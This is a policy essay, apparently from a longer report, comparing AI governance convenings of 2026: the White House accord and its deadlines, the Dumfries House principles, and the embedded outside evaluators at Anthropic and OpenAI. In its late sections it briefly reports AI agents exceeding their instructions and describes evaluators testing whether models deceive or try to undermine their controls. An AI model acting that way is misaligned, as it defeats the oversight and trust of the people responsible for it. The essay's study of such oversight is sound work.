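Researchers have had better data on voluntary promises in another dangerous industry, chemicals. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared for their reputations. The industry's main American trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that every member had to endorse. In its early years the programme had no outside inspection and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

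Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions reports that American law required plants to file every year, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. The reports began before Responsible Care did, which gave King and Lenox the baseline that the AI study lacks. Members were dirtier than comparable companies, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members.

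King and Lenox argue that because the public tends to judge chemical companies together, a member benefits from the programme's good name whether or not it spends money on its own plants. If nobody punishes members that do nothing, the programme attracts companies that want the reputation without the expense. Its supporters had hoped that peer pressure and shared know-how would be enough to prevent this.

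The comparison shows that a company's membership was a poor guide to how fast it would improve, but it does not prove that joining made companies worse. The members may have had harder problems to fix, much as the states that signed the IMF obligation differed from those that did not. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification, which suggests it had come to see the lack of checks as a weakness.

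There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so a laggard is less likely to go unnoticed. Measurement is the larger obstacle, because no law makes every developer publish the same safety figures each year. Researchers therefore could not repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies even if there were enough companies to study.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026, and afterwards posted a one-page accord online. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the signatories besides Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk,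 whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

It has four parts, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarises as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies promised to:

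- adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- give the staff who oversee those controls enough power to do so
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- set up a committee of the board to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

None of the accord's four steps limits what a company may build or release. The Seoul commitments had at least specified a situation in which a company must stop. The accord concerns how a company supervises itself, and each company decides what its controls should prevent.

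The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text does allow that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left questions unanswered (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would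 reduce the risks. King and Lenox's findings support the sceptics, although the accord includes an outside auditor, which Responsible Care at first lacked.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some signatories were already doing part of what they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had said before the lunch that they would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. For them, the auditor may be something they already planned, like the six weeks of testing that Alder had arranged before it signed anything. The promise could require more of Meta and SpaceX. But Illinois had passed its law requiring annual independent audits that July, so large developers would need an auditor by 2028 even without the promise.

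The most costly safety decision of that week came before the accord, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The company may have had the next day's lunch in mind, but nothing in the accord would have required the halt.

### The deadlines

The accord originally had no timetable. In early October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

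On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026) lists five dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
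| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The dates are an improvement. Before the Paris summit, a deadline led several companies to publish safety frameworks they had put off for months. This time, journalists can check on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. The task force also still exists and can follow up with the companies, whereas nobody had that job after the Seoul summit.

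Developers could meet most of the deadlines without changing much. Leading developers already employ safety teams, so some could satisfy the first item by renaming one. The standards due in January are internal, so each company can choose its own minimum. The date for the board committee is only a target.

The auditor is the most substantial item and also the least defined. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list doesn't specify who would qualify, how much of a company's systems an auditor may examine, or whether the findings will be public. The six companies gave themselves four weeks to choose an auditor, while the EU's AI Office was still consulting experts on what makes an evaluator independent almost two years after its code's drafters first raised the question.

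An internal team is useful only if managers listen to it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. Those who raised the concerns lacked the power to make the company act. The accord promises to empower such staff, but none of the five deadlines would show whether a company had done so.

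It is also unclear what will happen to a company that misses a date. A large developer that writes the new controls into its published safety framework risks a fine under California's SB 53 if it breaks them. It would avoid that risk by keeping the controls in a separate internal document.

None of the deadlines had arrived by the first week of December, so there is no conduct to judge yet. The most informative case will be a company that had no outside auditor before September. If it hires one by the end of the year and then changes a practice because of what the auditor finds, that will be good evidence that the accord had influence, though the state laws and the incidents of 2026 could also explain its actions.

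### The King's meeting at Dumfries House

Twelve days before the White House lunch, King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, the Scottish estate where his charity is headquartered. The guests included Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Faisal (2026) in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*. People from civil society also attended, according to D'Cruz (2026) in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*.

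Participants met to consider whether they could champion a shared set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, which had helped organise the scientists' dialogue of October 2023, then led eleven weeks of confidential discussions. It published ten principles on 4 December, the day after the White House released its deadlines. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on the principles.

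*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the text, which calls AI an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment. The text also says that power over AI should not go unaccountable, that AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that AI should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education. The principle closest to the developers' safety practices is that prudence at the frontier is common sense.

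Few people would object to these principles, and no company could easily break them. Like the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, they don't specify any tests for developers to run or conditions under which developers must stop. Careful readers can interpret the principle on human responsibility differently. Constantin reports that it requires humans to stay accountable where the stakes are highest, while ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that it requires humans to always be in control. Requiring control is much more demanding than requiring accountability, because a company can let a model make a decision and still accept the blame afterwards.

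The Dumfries House Principles are meant to help people judge their choices when AI presents new dilemmas. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to deeper questions of value.

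The companies seem only to have taken part, though some headlines implied that they had agreed to the principles. Ditchley's announcement lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as employers of contributors and mentions no signatures. Faisal reports that the principles have no list of signatories. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said "we welcome" them, which does not commit the company to anything. The lack of commitment may help explain why Microsoft and Amazon were willing to contribute here after declining to sign the White House accord.

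Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would then need to settle who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor systems as they change, and be able to step in when something goes wrong. This comes closer to a safety practice than anything in Constantin's summary of the principles.

The principles could still influence a later agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, attended the reception and wants the G20 to reach an agreement on AI. Officials drafting it could borrow wording that American companies have already helped to develop. The California legislature similarly borrowed the Asilomar principles, but that did not require any developer to do anything.

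The King's contribution was to bring people together. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said that the gathering "would not have been possible" without him. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributed the King's pull to the prestige of the palace and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. Executives also respond to power, and Huang attended Trump's meeting less than two weeks after the King's. The two hosts differed more in what they could ask of the companies. The King had little to bargain with, because a constitutional monarch cannot offer lighter regulation or threaten heavier regulation.

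### Deliberation or bargaining

In a bargain, unlike in deliberation, each side gives something up to get something it wants, and neither has to persuade the other. Most meetings involve some of both, but the difference affects how much an agreement can be trusted. An executive who has come to believe that outside audits prevent disasters will probably keep the auditor when political conditions change, while one who accepted an auditor to avoid a law may not.

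From what is known, the White House accord looks more like bargaining. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, Semafor, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for China's president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the House speaker. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape it. By the time the executives met, they had a finished text to accept or refuse.

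Each side also had something the other wanted. Hours before the lunch, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said that the executives had agreed to give communities near data centres more help with schools or energy costs, which would ease a political problem for him. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". None of these accounts documents an explicit trade of audits for freedom from regulation, but companies that promise to police themselves weaken the case for a law even without such a trade.

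Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that "the whole industry could come to". An agreement that everyone must accept tends to include only what the least willing participant will agree to. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch and both companies had signed the White House commitments in 2023. Amodei had publicly called for slower development that month, but he signed a text that did not slow anything down. He then said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". There is no sign that anyone changed their mind at the lunch.

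Dumfries House was probably closer to deliberation. The participants started with an open question, had eleven weeks, and included people with no product to sell. But outsiders can't confirm this because the discussions were confidential.

Confidentiality has advantages. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787, which met in private, with the French constituent assembly of 1789, which debated in front of spectators. The French speakers had to appeal to the common interest, but they also tried to please their audience and found it hard to back down. The American delegates could bargain more openly and admit when someone had convinced them. AI executives have similar reasons to prefer closed meetings, because it would be hard to tell journalists and investors that a model had behaved alarmingly in testing, or that the company would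 slow down if its rivals did.

Closed meetings are also fast, which is an advantage when models change every few weeks. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed document in about a week, while the EU's code of practice took more than nine months. But the EU published three drafts of its code, so campaigners could see that discrimination had been dropped from the list of mandatory risks and argue about it before the text was final. Nobody had that chance with the accord. If an early version had required companies to publish their audits, or to let the government choose the auditor, the public would not know that the requirement had existed or who had removed it.

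Secrecy also makes influence harder to trace, because researchers have only the final text and the recollections of people with an interest in how it looks. The account of how the accord came about comes from unnamed people who spoke to Semafor and Politico, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Even with closed meetings, the organisers could help researchers by publishing the drafts afterwards, or each company could state on the day of signing which of the promised steps it already takes. Such a statement would have given Wang and colleagues the baseline they lacked in 2023, and the six companies could still provide one before their first deadline on 31 December.

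## What separates the outputs that were adopted from those that were ignored

In September 2026 an idea that Mark Zuckerberg raised at a state dinner became a signed accord in about a week. By mid-November OpenAI was presenting its new programme for outside evaluators as a way of honouring that accord. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, several of them Turing Award winners, have been meeting since 2023, but no developer appears to have changed a policy because of them. Expertise alone therefore doesn't explain which advice companies adopt. Researchers who study environmental policy have long tried to explain similar results, and their explanations fit some of the AI convenings much better than others.

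### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The best-known explanation, which grew out of studies of water, farming, fisheries and weather forecasting, is that decision-makers are more likely to use advice they find salient, credible and legitimate. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces these terms with an example of one scientist advising one decision-maker. Unless the two talk, the scientist may answer a question the decision-maker does not face, and the advice then lacks salience, or relevance to a choice that someone has to make at the time. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision-maker must also judge credibility, or whose information is scientifically sound. Few decision-makers can check the science themselves, so they often go by who took part and which organisation was behind the work. If a second decision-maker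 with different interests then joins, both want to know whether the process was legitimate, meaning that it was unbiased and took their concerns seriously.

In their view, advice needs a minimum level of all three qualities, and strength in two cannot make up for too little of the third. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed, likewise argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work if they strengthen all three at once.

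The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience. It was intended mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it addressed questions that held little interest for them, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

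The High Plains Aquifer, which supplies farms across the middle of the United States, provides the example for credibility. By the late 1990s, managers of several local water districts in Texas were ready to regulate pumping. They had no close ties to university researchers or federal geologists, so they lacked the evidence to convince local people that limits were worthwhile. They also did not know which kind of limit would work best, so credibility was not their only problem. In southwest Nebraska, by contrast, a district manager and a county farming adviser brought farmers, officials and geologists together to build models of the aquifer. The models answered questions the farmers had asked, such as what would happen if they switched from corn to wheat.

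Some of the same researchers later compared assessments of problems such as climate change, acid rain and the loss of biodiversity. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) explains that the team first expected the content of reports to account for most of their influence, but found that influence depended much more on the long process around each report, in which scientists, officials and others gathered data, argued and learned from one another. The team also concluded that an assessment needs all three qualities but can still fail when it has them.

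Politics is one reason some outputs were adopted and others ignored. A study in the same book found that assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed. Compulsory audits of AI developers may have had a similar history. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that included them, and in 2025 the state's legislators cut them from SB 53. Illinois adopted them in July 2026, though the idea had hardly changed since 2024. However, Illinois has fewer leading AI companies to lobby against them.

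*Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks (Haas 1992), calls such a network an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to these networks when they face technical problems they do not understand, and the experts can then shape what those governments see as their interests. Power still limits the experts' influence. One study in the issue found that economists planning the settlement after the Second World War could agree only on matters away from the main political fights.

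Expert networks can also influence companies. When atmospheric scientists found evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases, were destroying the ozone layer, members of the network took the evidence to manufacturers as well as governments. Haas found in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that they helped shape the industry's own policies.

AI safety researchers form a looser network. Yoshua Bengio took part in the scientists' dialogues, chairs the International AI Safety Report, led a working group on the EU code, reviewed California's draft report and co-wrote the proposals for reforming the summits. People like him can carry ideas from one convening to the next without any document citing the source. But researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, so they lack the shared standards of evidence that Haas describes. They also depend on developers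 for information, because a developer usually knows more about its unreleased model than any outsider does. The atmospheric scientists, by contrast, could tell CFC manufacturers things they did not know.

### Trade-offs among the three qualities

Steps that strengthen one quality can weaken another. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, held two workshops and eight interviews with people who had worked between biodiversity science and policy, and identified four such trade-offs:

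- Scientists who spend time advising officials have less time for the research that earns them respect.
- Simple messages are easier to use but leave out uncertainty.
- Quick answers arrive in time for a decision but get less checking.
- Research that only answers officials' current questions can miss new problems.

They also mention, without studying it further, that a small high-level group meeting in private may coordinate better but lose the trust of everyone outside it. The White House accord fits this description. The EU code was instead developed through public drafts and months of argument.

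Some researchers doubt that the three qualities are the right ones. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, based on more than seventy interviews about urban water policy, argues that these qualities mostly reflect scientists' concerns. The policymakers cared more about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. Regular contact may matter too. *Systems thinking and modelling to support transformative change* mentions a survey in which members of the Scottish Parliament most valued information from trusted organisations they dealt with regularly. A permanent testing institute can build that kind of relationship, unlike a citizens' panel that meets once and disbands.

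### The nine cases compared

The table gives the usual pattern for each case or group of cases.

| Case | Specific action | Deadline | Who must respond | Monitor | Existing industry practice | Legal or financial backing | Uptake found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshops on AI | Seldom | None | Nobody | None | Some | None | Perhaps the staged release of GPT-2 |
| Bletchley | Government testing, in loose terms | None for testing | Companies, in loose terms | None | Some | Public money for a testing institute | Tests before release and repaired safeguards |
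| Seoul | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Signatories | None official | Yes, at three companies | None | Nine more frameworks, but weaker pause pledges |
| Paris and New Delhi | Publish usage data (New Delhi) | Geneva summit, 2027 | Signatories | None | Yes, at two companies | None | None yet on frontier safety |
| EU code | Many | Dates in the AI Act | Signatories | AI Office | Some | Legal duties and fines | xAI's overdue framework; other changes mostly hidden |
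| California working group | Some | None | Nobody formally | None | Yes | None until SB 53 | A state law |
| Public input run by companies | Proposed rules for models | None | Nobody but the company | None | Some | None | One new principle and one clarified rule |
| Citizens' panels outside companies | Seldom | None | Sometimes a public body | Seldom | Seldom | Only in Taiwan | Taiwan's advertising law; none on frontier safety |
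| Closed meetings of executives | Hire an outside auditor (2026) | From 31 December 2026 | Signatories | A task force (2026) | Some | None | An industry forum in 2023; too early for 2026 |

Outputs were most likely to be adopted when someone with the power to act already had a decision to make. Governor Newsom had vetoed one AI bill and needed another he could sign. Taiwan's ministry was preparing a law on online fraud. When biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already appointed a committee to write rules. A request from a government was not enough on its own. Belgium's government commissioned its citizens' panel on AI, but negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act before the panel first met. A pending decision also makes influence harder to prove, because the official would have decided something even without the advice.

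Outputs were also more likely to be adopted when they matched existing practice. Almost everything developers adopted after an AI convening was something at least one developer already did or had promised to do. This is discouraging by Downs and colleagues' test of depth, since companies most easily accept what requires the least change. But a practice that is routine at one company can be new to its rivals. The Seoul summit seems to have had the most effect on companies such as Meta, Amazon and G42, which could follow a model Anthropic had already published. Convenings have been better at spreading a practice from the leading companies to others than at getting the leaders to start one.

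Deadlines get companies to deliver only what is due. The Seoul deadline produced documents and the New Delhi deadline may produce usage data, but neither gives a company a reason to hold back a dangerous model. Companies took the first step, producing the Seoul frameworks, without legal backing. Legal backing matters more for sustaining a commitment, as the contrast between Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge and the EU code shows.

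The effect of a monitor is harder to judge because there have been few of them. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the White House task force is even newer. Nonprofits took on the role after Seoul, but they could only count and grade what companies published.

Outputs were no more likely to be adopted when more people took part or when participants deliberated more. More than 11,000 people took part in the consultation before the Paris summit, with little visible effect. Meta's forums involved far more discussion than Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, but only Anthropic named a change it had made. Discussion may still improve recommendations, but it does not seem to make a company more willing to accept them.

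Precise wording has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write commitments precisely, match them to each company's business, and let the public verify them. They note that the White House had asked companies that mostly did not develop models to strengthen the security of their model weights. Better wording would make it much easier to tell whether a company had kept its promise, but it might not make the company more likely to keep it. Several companies have since weakened their pause pledge, which was among the plainest promises made in Seoul.

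### Where the three qualities fail to predict the result

A lack of salience explains some of the failures. The Belgian and British citizens' panels, for example, came too late to influence the AI Act and the Bletchley declaration. Part of the trouble after Asilomar came from a lack of legitimacy, because the scientists had left out the public.

It is harder to explain why no developer seems to have adopted the scientists' red lines. The list had credibility because its supporters included some of the most respected people in the field. They came from both China and the West, which should have helped its legitimacy. It was also salient, because the scientists published it two months before the Seoul summit, when companies were about to promise thresholds for intolerable risks.

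By contrast, all six companies signed the White House accord even though it did badly on legitimacy. Zuckerberg circulated the draft privately, no scientific body is known to have reviewed it, and campaigners and the public had no chance to comment. The EU code also did badly on legitimacy, with complaints from both civil society groups and Meta, yet most leading developers signed it.

A defender of the theory could reply that people judge legitimacy differently. The accord may have seemed fair to executives who could ask for changes before they signed, and Cash and colleagues do treat the three qualities as judgements that vary between audiences. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because after any success a researcher can look for an audience that found the process fair. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) similarly call the concepts hazy and note that they have a variety of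 meanings, in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*.

The theory also gives little weight to what people would have to give up to follow advice. The red lines would have restricted what developers could build, while the accord asked for internal controls and an auditor. The size of the sacrifice and the balance of power probably explain more of the difference between them than the quality of the advice does. The three qualities seem to better explain why officials ignore advice they could easily have taken than why companies refuse to give up something valuable.

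### Problems with comparing the cases

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially as the features tend to occur together. California's working group had a governor who wanted a law, legislators with a bill ready, and companies that already published frameworks. Its success doesn't show which of these were necessary. The cases also overlap, since Bengio worked on several of them and the EU's drafters cited two of the summits.

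Comparisons like this one over-represent famous convenings because they are easier to study. A workshop whose statement nobody read will rarely be included, which makes convenings as a whole look more influential than they are. Influence can also go unrecorded, which leads to the opposite error. An engineer may redesign a test after a conversation at a conference and never mention it, or a company's lawyers may persuade it to drop a plan because of a draft code that never became final. Researchers cannot count such cases, so they cannot say which error is larger.

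Convenings in the same row of the table can also differ greatly. Taiwan's deliberation on online fraud and the People's Panel on AI share a row, although the first preceded a law and the second had no visible effect.

### One requirement, from company policy to law

Following one requirement over time avoids some of these problems. The duty to publish a safety framework is the best candidate, because it began as a company's own policy and several jurisdictions have since made it law.

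Anthropic's framework of September 2023 showed that a developer could publish thresholds and keep selling its models, and it gave other companies an example to copy. The British government then endorsed such frameworks by including them in its list of good practices, but OpenAI was the only other company to publish one that year.

The Seoul summit added a deadline and an audience of governments. Published frameworks rose from three just before the summit to twelve about a year later. Every signatory also made the pause pledge that Anthropic had earlier made for itself. But signatories that published nothing suffered no penalty.

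Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand more information if a developer's framework or safety report is inadequate. In return, the public lost some access to these documents.

California's SB 53 kept safety frameworks public and made them enforceable. The law led few new companies to write one, but a company that ignores its own policy in 2026 may be breaking the law, whereas in 2024 it risked embarrassment. Illinois has since added a requirement for independent audits.

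A threshold in a framework can affect a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards at that level. OpenAI wrote that rule itself, and had published its first framework before the Seoul summit. By the time it applied the rule to Astra, however, California law had given it another reason not to ignore the result.

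The pause pledge began in one company's policy and more companies adopted it at Seoul, but California left it out of SB 53. Governments required companies to have a plan but let them decide how much risk it should allow.

### Outside evaluators and the other causes of change in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond publishing plans and promised to admit embedded evaluators, who come from another organisation but work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

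Both companies already allowed some outside testing. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the groups it had worked with, and said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model. By early 2026, outside testers had deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they monitored AI. Each company approved what private information METR could disclose.

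Anthropic was the first to act. Six days after Amodei's essay, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had started.

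METR's six-member team has company laptops and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

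OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Apollo may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, in which its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised.

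Several events in 2026 could have prompted these changes, and their dates rule some of them out.

| Possible cause | Date | Connection with evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control order against Anthropic | 12 June to 1 July | Neither company appears to have mentioned one |
| Illinois audit law | July | Large developers will need an outside auditor by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body | July | Led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about testing |
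| Incidents involving AI agents | July onwards | Strengthened calls for outside checks |
| European Commission's requests for information | 24 August | Asked how much access developers give outside evaluators |
| White House accord | 29 September | Came after both pledges, but both companies later cited it |
| California's subpoena to OpenAI | 29 September | Came after both pledges |

Anthropic's explanation is partly strategic. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning that rivals could agree to slow down only if each could confirm that the others had done so. In its October announcement, the company added that more powerful models need harder risk assessments. It also said that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors.

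The security incidents probably influenced the timing most. Сизов notes that since late August a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two. But the incidents cannot be the whole explanation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the three companies had begun discussing a standards body before September's alarm, in response to Hassabis's essay.

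The export-control order had a more direct effect than any convening. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. No summit has taken a frontier model off the market. Developers may also have learned from the order to offer checks of their own before the government imposed something worse, but no direct evidence supports this, and the pledges came more than two months after the order ended.

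The process of drafting the EU code may have contributed to the pledges through the law. The code, which came out of a convening, calls for access for outside evaluators. Nineteen days before the pledges, the European Commission sent the first formal requests in its inquiry to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and one question was how much access outside evaluators get. The dates alone don't establish a connection, and neither company appears to have said that the law influenced its decision, though a company under investigation has little reason to admit that a regulator's question changed its mind.

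Competition best explains OpenAI's pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a response to Anthropic's. A developer that refused the same scrutiny would have looked as if it had something to hide. Safety frameworks spread in a similar way in 2023, when OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic.

The White House accord cannot have caused either pledge, because the companies signed it 17 days later. Its effect on what happened next is less clear. Anthropic mentions the accord after its own earlier commitment. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI says it is keeping its promises under the accord but leaves out Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an external auditor of a company's controls, which is much easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-level access. The convening may therefore have given OpenAI a lower standard to measure itself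 by. The accord could still have helped keep the programme going once public attention moved elsewhere.

Critics also dispute how much the evaluators can achieve. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, quoting METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one source of income but does not change those ties. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is normal for security flaws, but it could delay bad news until after a launch.

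A more basic problem is that evaluators can't stop anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults they find. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. If it became law, a company could no longer end the arrangement at will.
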